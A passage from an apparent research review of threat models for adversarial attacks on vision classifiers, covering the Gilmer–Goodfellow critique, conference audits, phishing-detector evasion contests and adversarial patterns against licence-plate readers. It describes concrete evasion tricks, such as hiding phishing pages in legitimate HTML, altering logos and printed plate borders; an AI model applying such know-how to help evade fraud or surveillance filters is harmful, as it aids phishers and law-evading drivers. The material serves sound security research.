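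| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | A spam email that still has to advertise its product |
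| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The attacker's starting point matters as much as the size of the change. In the boxing example, the pirate has to work with that particular match, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with an odd crop or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer who hides an advertisement in an image draws the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a change against.

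The usual rules in defence papers don't quite match any row of the table. The norm-bounded attacker has to start from an image drawn at random from the data. The closest row is the indistinguishable perturbation, and many of the papers suggested that the changes were dangerous because people would not see them.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers have to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train on them, which is much easier than preparing for every possible attack. Many papers on detecting adversarial examples never specified which order they assumed. Their detectors failed against attackers who knew about them, though some might have been useful against attackers who did not.

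### The search for a case that needs invisibility

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need the change to be invisible, and found none. Subtlety often helps, because an unnoticed attack lasts longer and is easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start with a different image. The researchers then went through the scenarios that defence papers used as motivation and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation.

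In the stop sign scenario, an attacker alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars misread it and crash at the junction. Published attacks of this kind used conspicuous stickers, took considerable effort and expertise, and might not have worked on a deployed system. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. Designers of self-driving cars must in any case plan for signs that the wind has blown down and for pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them.

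In one well-known study of face recognition, attackers wore glasses with printed patterns to pass as someone on a list of authorised people. Gilmer and colleagues think that if a guard is watching, the attacker would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the camera. They find it more convincing to imagine attackers who are on a list of banned people and want to get any one of their group in. Those attackers could use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face, even if it doesn't resemble the wearer.

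In the licence plate example, a driver alters a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The driver has some reason to be subtle, since the police may stop the car for something else and notice the plate. But people can review the photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can contest the ticket, so a misreading does little more than bring in a human reviewer. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud would stop both the camera and the reviewer from reading the plate.

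A fraudster alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. The machine keeps an image of the cheque, and a bank teller who compares that image with the transaction will easily see the mismatch. The bank therefore reverses the payment sooner than it would after ordinary forgery, which people already practise and which leaves no such mismatch.

These comparisons are persuasive but informal. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and don't claim to understand every system they mention. They also give no cost figures for the attacks. The stop sign case is the strongest because the alternative is so easy. The face recognition case depends on how attentive the guard is, and a prosthetic mask good enough to fool a person at close range may be harder to obtain than a pair of printed glasses.

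Failing to find an example also does not prove that none exists, and within a few months *AdVersarial* (2018) offered one. It studies perceptual ad blockers, which use a classifier to recognise advertisements by their appearance, and says in direct answer to Gilmer and colleagues that the usual threat model suits this case perfectly. A website wants visitors to see an advertisement exactly as designed, but wants the blocker to mistake it for ordinary content. The paper tests eight ad classifiers, seven visual and one for radio. It also constructs a single perturbation that a site could apply to any combination of page and advertisement, with a success rate near 100%.

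Ad blocking fits the rules better than any of the four scenarios above. The advertisement is a given starting point, the site controls its pixels directly, and a developer can install the blocker and test against it. It is less clear whether the changes must be invisible. A site might well accept a faint visible texture on its advertisements if nothing subtler would beat the blocker, and the case would then belong under content preservation. Even so, the example is enough to weaken the claim from no real cases to few.

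In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) later defends a different part of the rules, the random starting point. He returns to the patterned glasses and imagines a guard who photographs everyone at the door. An attacker who has to test each pair of glasses in person risks arrest with every failure. The relevant quantity is then the share of people for whom some pair works, which is close to the standard measure of how often an attacker can turn a randomly chosen input into an error. If the attacker can buy the same recognition system and test it at home, the measure is less meaningful, since it indicates only how hard it would be to recruit a person with a suitable face.

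### Pixel distance and human perception

Gilmer and colleagues argue that even if an attacker needed to go unnoticed, an lp limit would be the wrong constraint, because it excludes many changes that people overlook. Their example is a one-pixel sideways shift of an image, which hardly anyone would notice but which is large in any lp norm.

Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large l2 or l-infinity distance. If the left half of a 32-by-32-pixel image is black and the right half is white, a one-pixel shift changes a column of 32 pixels from one extreme to the other. With three values per pixel, 96 values change, so the l2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, and the l-infinity distance is 1, the maximum possible. Both are far beyond the usual CIFAR-10 limit, which allows an l2 distance of at most 1.74 and an l-infinity distance of at most 0.031.

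Raising ε until it covers the shift doesn't solve the problem, because a limit large enough to include every subtle change would also include many glaring ones, and eventually pictures of something else. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures by Wang and Bovik that are all the same l2 distance from one photograph, though some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious, which no formula on pixel values can capture.

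The best answer to this objection is that Goodfellow and colleagues used the norm in 2014 for a more modest purpose, to keep an image's true label fixed without human inspection. This only requires that changes within the limit preserve the label, even if the limit excludes many other changes that would also preserve it. Any error within the limit is therefore a real error, but a model with no such errors has passed a test on only a very small share of the images that matter.

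### Attacks outside the norm limit

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness to norm-bounded attacks carries over to a wider set of attacks, using the strongest defence then available for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained that network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value in the l-infinity norm, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues instead required that the altered image still clearly show the original digit.

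The *background attack* left the digit alone and altered the background at will. Any pixel within two steps, horizontally and vertically combined, of a pixel brighter than 0.7 counted as part of the digit, and the rest counted as background. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. The *lines attack* drew a line across the image at a random angle and tried another line if the network still answered correctly. It needed a median of six queries to cause an error. It used no gradients and needed no access to the network's weights or training data.

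Neither result contradicts what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, since both attacks far exceed the 0.3 limit. The altered images lie so far from the originals that an lp limit wide enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that further progress under the usual rules would ever stop such an attack. The evidence is narrow, covering one network and one very simple dataset. There is also no matching figure for the lines attack on an undefended network, so six queries could be an improvement or a decline.

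Results on other datasets are similar. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a Modern Descartes blog post about the critique, quotes an experiment in which researchers applied ten random combinations of shift and rotation to each image and kept the one the model handled worst. Accuracy fell by 26% on MNIST, 72% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet. None of these transformations requires a gradient, and a person would recognise every picture.

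Defenders of research on small perturbations can reply that the problem was always meant as a first step. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, confirm that norm-bounded examples were meant in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would also apply to harder problems. They complain that this didn't happen. The best solutions, such as adversarial training, train directly on the quantity that the benchmark measures, and the resulting robustness seemed not to extend to other threat models. Modern Descartes rejects the same defence for a different reason, which is that even the toy problem is hard to score because measured robustness is only an upper bound on true robustness. By mid-2018, later work had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

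In his own footnote to the critique, Goodfellow says he regards research on small perturbations as useful basic science when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks. He also thinks it may later matter for the kinds of security that the paper discusses, though experiments from 2018 can't settle whether it will. His view suggests judging such work by what it teaches about networks rather than by its score under attack.

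A stronger version of the reply holds that defenders can't avoid the problem of invisible changes. Any change that people can't see also preserves the content of the image, so a model that withstands every content-preserving change must also withstand every invisible one.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that researchers should solve the small problem first, or that a method that solves it will help with the rest. Gilmer and colleagues use the same form of argument to recommend a different order. A model that withstands a skilled attacker who may make any content-preserving change must also withstand an unskilled one who tries random lines, rotations and noise. Withstanding the unskilled attacker is therefore also a necessary step. It is easier to measure, and unskilled attackers may well be more common. Gilmer and colleagues propose training on some families of transformation and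 testing on others that the model has never seen.

The argument from necessity also assumes that the aim is a model with no errors under attack, but practical security work often aims for less. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter by Sculley and colleagues that dealt with one common trick, deliberately misspelling words such as drug names. The filter still made mistakes in the worst case and didn't end spam, but it was useful because it stopped something spammers were actually doing.

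### Test error and Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues also argue that defences can make a model less secure. In what they call the *test set attack*, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. A defended model makes more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one, so it is easier to attack this way. They conclude that researchers should assume any rise in test error makes a system less secure.

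They illustrate the point with Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog. Twitter users posted pictures that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably knew nothing about the app's model and had no special training in machine learning.

Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper includes his view in a separate subsection. For security, he argues, the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, occur in many models at once, and work every time. A model could have very few errors overall and still be trivial to attack. For example, the fast gradient sign method finds an error in most undefended models with a single calculation, even though the images it produces make up a vanishingly small part of all possible images.

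He would instead choose between models by estimating the conditions in which they will run. Assuming that no attacker will ever appear is usually too optimistic, and assuming that every input comes from one is too pessimistic. He cites a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. The reasoning matches the break-even calculation in the previous section, and the threshold is similar.

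In 2019 Goodfellow worked through the test set attack in more detail. If a model has an error rate r on ordinary images, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake, and can then submit the same image again and again. Over m submissions, the error rate under attack is

(m − 1/r) / m.

If r is 2% and m is 10,000, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an error and then causes one every time, so the total error rate is about 99.5%. To keep the total down to 5%, the model would need an error rate on ordinary images of about 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks that for many tasks no classifier could reach that rate, because some images are inherently ambiguous.

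The formula weakens the claim that defended models are insecure because their test error is higher. The leading defended model for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench gets 6.32% of ordinary images wrong, and the best undefended model of 2024 gets 0.50% wrong. The attacker needs about 16 attempts against the first and 200 against the second. Over 10,000 submissions, both models fail almost completely, with error rates of 99.8% and 98.0%.

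The difference matters more when attempts are limited. If the operator blocks an account after ten submissions, an attacker who guesses has a 48% chance of finding an error in the defended model and a 5% chance in the undefended one. But an attacker who can compute perturbations for the undefended model will succeed at the first attempt. Test error alone therefore can't determine which model is safer, because that also depends on whether the likely attacker guesses or computes perturbations.

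Gilmer and colleagues also emphasised test error because of an earlier proof by Gilmer and others. It showed that, on an artificial dataset, any error on ordinary inputs implies further errors close to most other inputs, so the only way to make a model more robust in the l2 norm is to reduce its errors on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody had shown such a tight link for photographs. Later benchmark results suggest that the link is looser there, because the leading defended models make more errors on ordinary inputs than undefended ones and are still far more robust.

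Goodfellow proposes that deployed models should keep changing, so that attackers can't keep exploiting an error once they find it. Adversarial training, certified defences and better accuracy all leave the model fixed, so an attacker can exploit any remaining mistake indefinitely.

### Whether papers changed

The first large attempt to change the rules came within two months. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest without any norm limit. Goodfellow was again one of the authors. Under the proposed rules:

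- A defender submits a model that labels a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains.
- Attackers receive the model's code and weights and may submit any picture at all.
- Human judges must agree unanimously that the picture clearly shows a bird or clearly shows a bicycle.
- A single confident wrong answer defeats the model, but abstaining doesn't count as an error.
- To qualify, the model must correctly label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures, which prevents it from abstaining on everything.
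- The first model to survive for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on it wins half of the prize money.

The contest began with a warm-up in which models had to withstand three fixed attacks, two on pixels and one using shifts and rotations. This order followed the view that the restricted problem comes before the general one. The organisers nevertheless expected many entries to be tailored to these three attacks and to fail against any others. The paper sets out the rules but reports no contest results.

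Using human judges instead of a norm answers the objections about perception and about other attacks. The attacker is still unrealistic, because nobody gains anything by passing off a bird as a bicycle and few attackers would have the model's weights. Brown and colleagues were testing for worst-case behaviour in general, including accidents.

The contest also shows why norm limits are convenient. People had to inspect every picture, so the organisers limited each team to ten attacks a day. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the critique, suggests that small perturbations may have become popular because one short equation defines them and researchers can study them without knowing about any particular application.

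Two years after the critique, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) said that most research still judged networks by their accuracy on adversarially modified test images, and that it was unclear how this standard applied to real deployments of vision models.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which audited the 2019 to 2021 proceedings of the four leading security conferences (CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS and IEEE Security and Privacy). Of 1,549 papers, 131 looked relevant from their session, title or abstract, and 88 of these turned out, when read, to be about attacks on machine-learning systems or defences against them. Two of the audit's authors independently read each of the 88 papers and answered twelve questions about it.

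| What the papers did | Papers out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Studied only deep learning | 78 (89%) |
| Ran their experiments on images | 63% |
| Concerned evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples | 52% |
| Released their source code | 51% |
| Experimented on a real machine-learning system | 20% |
| Measured the cost of an attack or defence in some way | 57% |
| Didn't mention cost at all | 27% |
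| Gave a cost in money | 3 |

The cost figures matter most to the 2018 argument, which assumes that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Testing whether a perturbation is cheaper than knocking over a sign requires a price for both. Only three papers gave any prices. One used commercial projectors, some of which cost a few hundred dollars, to attack object detectors, and two calculated that the queries for their attacks would cost a few dollars at commercial rates. In slides from February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues add that no paper measured human effort. Attack papers usually counted queries, and defence papers measured lost performance.

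Some trends were encouraging. The share of papers that measured cost in any way rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the next two years. More papers also limited what the attacker knew or how many queries it could make. But papers still used terms inconsistently. One paper's "grey-box" attacker, who knows everything except the training data, matched what another paper called "white-box".

Apruzzese and colleagues consider each of the papers correct on its own terms, and think it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They object to what the papers collectively leave out. They would like reviewers to accept defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more likely. One reviewer of their own paper cautioned that a defence may reasonably assume attackers can only send queries, but shouldn't depend on attackers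 not knowing how it works.

The audit is a limited test of whether the critique changed anything, because it has no figures from before 2018 to compare with. It didn't record how many papers used a norm limit, and about half of the 88 concern other problems, such as poisoned training data or stolen models. It also covers security conferences, where reviewers are more likely to ask about the attacker. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues criticised had appeared at machine-learning conferences, where realistic threat models may have been rarer.

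Later reviews still find research that gives attackers improbable advantages. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines a published attack on a healthcare detection model. In practice, the attacker would need help from the organisation's technical staff, and anyone with that help could bypass the model altogether. The paper argues that researchers judge attacks less strictly than defences. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that the threat models behind the six most studied attacks all apply somewhere in industry, but that research often gives attackers information that real attackers seldom have.

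Reviewers have begun to record how far research on attacks considers realism. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers 53 papers on attacks against models that use tabular data, and examines each paper's method and its attention to practical constraints. In image classification, researchers still compare defences using norm-bounded attacks, both on RobustBench, which appeared after the critique, and in recent papers such as the one by Wu and colleagues.

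## How people attack deployed vision systems in practice

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly from hypothetical scenarios. Apruzzese and colleagues, who audited the security conferences, also looked for real attacks. Four of the six researchers worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence. They began the project after a research seminar in July 2022 where attendees from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The paper's title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, echoes that remark.

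The claim is about only one way of making an adversarial example. A phisher who stretches a logo until a detector misses it has made one in the broad sense without calculating anything. Someone whose program tries thousands of patterns and keeps the one that works best has optimised against a model, but may never have used a gradient. The title could therefore be true even if people attack vision systems every day.

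### The incident search and the phishing detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. They found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or relied on gradients. The search dates from 2022 and could find only attacks that somebody had noticed and reported.

They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a deep-learning phishing detector it had deployed. A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another familiar firm to collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave about 9,000 samples scores close to the boundary between phishing and legitimate pages, so experts had to sort them by hand.

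The researchers examined the phishing pages in this set to find out why the detector had failed on them. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. On their conference poster, they attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that developers couldn't have predicted. A phisher can cause such a failure without knowing that a detector exists, perhaps just by copying a brand or page design that the model has never seen.

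A small subset of the remaining pages showed signs of deliberate evasion, and Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) mentions two of the tricks the study found. Phishers changed the style of the company's name and stretched its logo. Both tricks change how the page looks, which suggests that the detector judged pages at least partly by appearance. A hurried victim would still recognise the brand. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the tactics as cheap and decades old, and found no sign that the phishers had used gradients.

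Ji and colleagues studied a much larger set of real phishing pages, reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. After removing error pages and limiting the number of near-duplicates, they had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. They ran these through detectors from the research literature, which compare a page's logo or whole screenshot with stored images of known brands. They first retrained the detectors on the same updated set of brands.

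| Detector | What it compares | Phishing pages caught, known brands | Phishing pages caught, all brands | False alarms on legitimate pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logo | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| PhishIntention | Logo, plus a check for a login form | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshot | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Screenshot | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

Even Phishpedia, the best of these four at catching phishing, missed about three pages in ten when the set included unfamiliar brands. Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the logo or changed its colours, and one had written Facebook's name in capitals in a different font. Others had left out the login form, which PhishIntention checks for. In a smaller sample of 4,190 pages, 2,155 had no such form.

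These results show which pages got past the detectors, but they are weaker evidence of what the phishers intended. The detectors were research models, and the phishers may have been trying to get past a different filter or none at all. Ji and colleagues also made small, optimised perturbations to the logos of 110 brands and found that these attacks transferred between detectors. Optimised attacks could therefore have helped the phishers, but changing or deleting a logo is much easier.

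### The anti-phishing contest

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a 2021 contest that let outsiders attack a phishing detector under known rules. The company, which supplied the detector, gave contestants ten artificial phishing pages and seven models of increasing difficulty. Contestants could change a page's code in any way as long as the page looked exactly the same in a browser. They earned one point for each page that a model gave a phishing score below 0.1, up to a maximum of 70. Ties went to whoever had sent fewer queries.

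| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 |
| 6 | 40 | 1,113 |
| 7 | 36 | 129 |
| 8 | 4 | 98 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

Submitting all ten pages to all seven models once took 70 queries, so the winners used the equivalent of fewer than five full submissions. CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about the system, had needed about 5,000 queries to get a perfect score.

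The winning team, from the security firm Kaspersky, considered training substitute models on the detector's outputs, the black-box method described earlier for traffic signs. But when they entered, the leader already had full marks with 343 queries, and the substitute attack would have needed far more. They relied instead on "domain expertise and pure chance". Their work on phishing had taught them several ways to hide a page's contents in code. They guessed that the harder models were reacting to unusual mixtures of characters, so they surrounded the hidden page with Bible verses. Ryan Reeves, who came third, found a legitimate home page that all seven models accepted and hid the phishing page inside its code.

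Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the first-placed team submitted its solution last, while the third-placed contestant submitted first. Counting queries therefore misses a large part of the effort behind an attack, which is the time experts spend on it.

The contest is only indirect evidence about vision systems, because the models took the page's HTML code as input, not an image. Its rules also discouraged automated search by breaking ties in favour of fewer queries. But contestants' changes had to be invisible in the browser, a condition close to the strictest in the research literature. Four of the nine contestants met it for every page and model, and at least two of those four did so without computing a gradient.

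In the contest's malware track, the Kaspersky team trained a neural network on a public dataset and used its gradients to alter malicious files so that the network rated them less suspicious. The altered files fooled that network and several other models the team had trained on the same data. Five of the six contest models still detected them, and the sixth was poor at detecting malware in general. The team did better by studying which features mattered and making malicious files resemble a clean Windows file. That earned enough points for second place, but the team dropped to sixth after the organisers checked whether the files still worked and found that many didn't.

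The following year the organisers stopped counting queries towards the score and added a face-recognition track. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 891,640 requests for face recognition and 78,214 for phishing. These totals suggest that the low counts of 2021 were partly due to the scoring, though they don't show how contestants chose their images. An attacker would have little reason to make so few queries to a service that doesn't limit them.

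### Illicit adverts, spam, copied video and face checks

Outside phishing, people who evade vision systems for money or convenience mostly use simple methods too.

| Attacker | Aim | Method | Main cost | Optimised against a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser of illicit sexual content | Get an advert past moderation | Noise, colour changes, overlaid boxes, odd shapes | Image editing | Not needed |
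| Spammer | Get an advert past a text filter | Advert drawn as a picture | Image editing | Not needed |
| Video pirate | Get a copy past a copyright filter | Cropping or refilming | Some loss of picture quality | Not needed |
| Impostor at a face check | Pass as somebody else | Photograph, replayed video or mask | From a printout to a custom-made mask | Not needed |
| Driver avoiding tolls or fines | Stop a camera reading the plate | Tint, cover or altered plate | A cover, and the risk of prosecution | Not needed |
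| Buyer of patterned clothing or a car wrap | Avoid automated tracking | Computer-generated pattern | The garment or wrap | Yes, by the designer |

The illicit adverts are the best-documented case involving ordinary photographs. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied sexual images that advertisers had altered to evade filters for explicit content. Their findings came from over 4,000 such images, according to Class Central's summary of the conference talk. They remark that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to the adversarial techniques cybercriminals were actually using.

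The alterations are easy to see. In slides about the study, Yuan and colleagues list added noise, changed colours, abnormal shapes, transparent boxes and the promotional text itself. They contrast these pictures with the usual research examples, where the noise is small and nearly indistinguishable. The advertiser can accept visible damage as long as the picture still attracts customers. The image was also only one part of the scheme. In one case, the link behind the picture passed through a URL shortener run by Sina and a redirector at SoHu, two large Chinese internet companies, before it reached the advertiser's site.

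None of the listed alterations requires calculation. An advertiser could still post several versions and keep the ones that get through, which would amount to a slow, manual black-box attack. Spammers and video pirates can work the same way, because they lose little when a message or upload is rejected and learn something about the filter from each attempt.

An attacker can try to pass a face check by holding up a photograph of the account holder. This attack relies on the recognition model correctly matching the face to the account, and it succeeds when the liveness check fails to detect that the camera is seeing a photograph rather than a live person. Better robust accuracy would not stop it, because a model trained to resist small pixel changes would still recognise the face in the photograph.

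### Patterns aimed at licence-plate readers

Drivers have strong reasons to evade automatic licence-plate readers, which photograph passing cars and convert their plates to text. In October 2025 the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office warned that people were tinting, covering and altering their plates to avoid tolls, red-light cameras and police officers (News4JAX, *What license plate covers, frames are now illegal*, 2025).

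Some people in the United States now also have a political reason to attack these systems. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a growing movement against plate readers such as those made by the Atlanta company Flock Safety. Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology. DeFlock, a group that tracks the cameras, counts more than 130,000 AI-powered plate readers on American streets. Schappert's *Fighting Flock* (2026) reports that opponents are trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. These patterns are the closest real-world counterpart to the attacks in the research literature, but so far the evidence for them comes mostly from demonstrations.

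In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested how well an attacker with little money or expertise could fool a license plate reader. They designed a printed border that goes around a plate without covering any of it, and used commercial AI coding assistants to write all the software. The attack cost under $100, about half of it for printing. Under the best conditions, the border reduced the reader's accuracy by 60%. A second version made the reader report a chosen false number 18% of the time.

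Those figures come from one car, one plate and one open-source reader, and the researchers had that reader's code and weights, which a driver passing a Flock camera does not have. The open-source reader also failed to detect many plates that had no border, so Kalidasu and Ganapathy measured the reduction against photographs of the bare plate. They had no financial interest in fooling a camera and did not attack anyone else's system.

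Other designers want the public to use their patterns. The Blaze describes a project by Max Harari that computes a greyscale pattern for a license plate frame. The pattern is meant to stop license plate readers from detecting the plate while leaving it legible to people. Benn Jordan made a decal with a similar purpose. According to Carscoops, it doesn't hide the numbers or add a reflective coating.

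In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen brought a Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns for fooling surveillance cameras to Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) says the car fooled surveillance cameras in a demonstration. Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* (2026) reports that a Flock camera recorded the car, but the camera's software did not recognise it as a car. Swearingen also sells clothing with the patterns. He asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had raised nearly $80,000 when Auto.cz reported on the project.

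Swearingen's customers are people paying for privacy, not researchers, and someone else has done the optimisation for them. Artists who use tools to protect their pictures also rely on optimisation done by others. Once a designer can sell a finished pattern, it matters much less whether the wearer could compute a gradient. Swearingen described his method as a kind of automated trial and error, so the literal claim about gradients might hold even if his product succeeded.

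It's less clear how well the patterns work. Swearingen says they defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms, and Jalopnik infers from this that they can also fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI, a face-recognition service. But attacks that fool one model don't reliably fool others, so the result doesn't support that inference. The Flock demonstration is better evidence, but it involved only one car.

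Ordinary errors also make informal tests of plate patterns hard to interpret. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that the town's Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. At that rate, the cameras would fail to read a plate with a useless pattern correctly on about seven passes out of ten. To find out whether a pattern works, a driver would have to make repeated passes with and without it, as Kalidasu and Ganapathy did with their photographs.

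### The legal response

A Florida law that took effect on 1 October 2025 made obscuring a licence plate a second-degree misdemeanour. It was previously a traffic infraction punishable by a fine. Offenders now face up to 60 days in jail, according to WOKV's *Florida’s new license plate law could lead to jail time for drivers*. One police department's reasons for the change included catching hit-and-run drivers and making sure that automated systems can read plates, according to WOGX's *New Florida license plate law* (2025).

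The change was probably not aimed specifically at adversarial patterns. *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* (Marsey, 2025), a lawyer's guide to the rules, notes that their substance remained nearly identical apart from the penalty. But a rule against interfering with the recording of a plate applies however the interference works. Carscoops considers the wording broad enough to cover Jordan's decal, although it's unclear whether legislators intended that.

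A legal penalty has an advantage for operators over a technical defence because it makes attacks riskier without lowering the plate reader's accuracy. But it can also punish drivers who weren't attacking the system. One driver in Broward County received a criminal citation after leaving a dealership in a new car with the plate frame the dealer had put on it. News4JAX's *Florida law challenged in federal court after drivers face criminal charges* (2026) reports that the driver's lawyers have sued in federal court to have the law declared unconstitutional. About three months after the law took effect, the state's motor vehicle department told police that frames were legal if they left the plate number and registration sticker visible. News4JAX had earlier reported that law enforcement interpreted the law more strictly, so that drivers couldn't cover even a slogan.

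Patterns placed away from the plate may escape such rules. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas because it lies entirely outside the plate, though this is their own reading of the statute and earlier cases. Auto.cz says that wrapping a car in a pattern isn't illegal so far, but that authorities may try to ban it. If they don't, operators would have to rely on technical defences, as Kalidasu and Ganapathy predict for any practical attack that stays within the law.

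### Whether missing reports mean missing attacks

The incident search is the weakest part of the evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues, because an attack reaches a public database only if the victim notices it, identifies the cause and reports it. The cause is especially hard to identify when the attacker used an optimised perturbation, because the misreading looks like any other mistake by the model and the firm may not keep the image long enough for anyone to study it.

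The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how often attacks get reported. If n attacks have taken place and each has an independent probability q of appearing in the database, the probability of finding none is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, a search would find none of 50 attacks 61% of the time, but it would miss all of 500 attacks less than 1% of the time. If q is only 0.1%, it would miss all 500 about 61% of the time. A failed search is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that victims recognise, but weak evidence about rare or quiet ones.

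There is reason to think that q is low. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), an interview study, found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier work in stating that such attacks happen significantly more often than many practitioners realise. However, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which surveyed practitioners partly to estimate how many incidents the media had missed, concluded that machine-learning incidents were less common than other security incidents. These findings cover machine-learning systems in general, so they don't show how often people attack vision models.

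The phishing-detector study does not depend on public reports, but it has a selection problem of its own. Its 9,000 samples were pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. A fully successful attack would have led the detector to classify the page as legitimate with high confidence, so the experts would never have seen it. In the 2021 contest, the winners' pages scored between 0.017 and 0.087, where a low score indicated a safe page. Comparable pages in a commercial system might well be missing from a sample of uncertain cases.

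The hand-examined subset was also small. If the 100 published pages were a random sample and an analyst could always recognise an optimised page, finding none would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such pages were optimised. Both assumptions are uncertain, especially the second when perturbations are small, because nobody can see them in a screenshot.

Ji and colleagues' data help with the selection problem because their pages came from reports by security firms, banks and internet providers, regardless of how any one detector had classified them. They also found mostly simple tricks. Together with the study of illicit adverts, this makes a good case that visible, low-effort changes are common among people who attack image filters for profit. The evidence can't rule out a smaller number of attackers who use optimisation and leave no visible trace.

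Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." On their poster they call the task a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof nobody can reasonably be expected to supply, and they ask for research on the forensics of adversarial examples. A method that could tell optimised images from ordinary misclassified ones would let firms search their records for attacks, provided they had kept the images.

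Until then, the better argument for the title is economic. Attackers have no reason to compute gradients while a stretched logo or a plate cover works. According to a comment quoted on the poster, the main expense of optimised attacks is the engineering needed to build a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious watermarks, rather than the gradient calculation. Part of that expense is already falling, since Kalidasu and Ganapathy had AI coding assistants do all of their programming. But they still had to design their border for a single plate, and they had the model's weights.

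## Why attacks on a model often fail against the whole system

Attackers who can stretch a logo or cover a number plate have little need for optimised perturbations, which may not work anyway. Fooling a classifier (model-level success) often doesn't change what the finished product does (system-level success). A product may capture images through a camera, compress them, combine detections over time, and limit how often outsiders can test it. Any of these can stop an attack that works on the model alone.

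### Published attacks on four commercial cars

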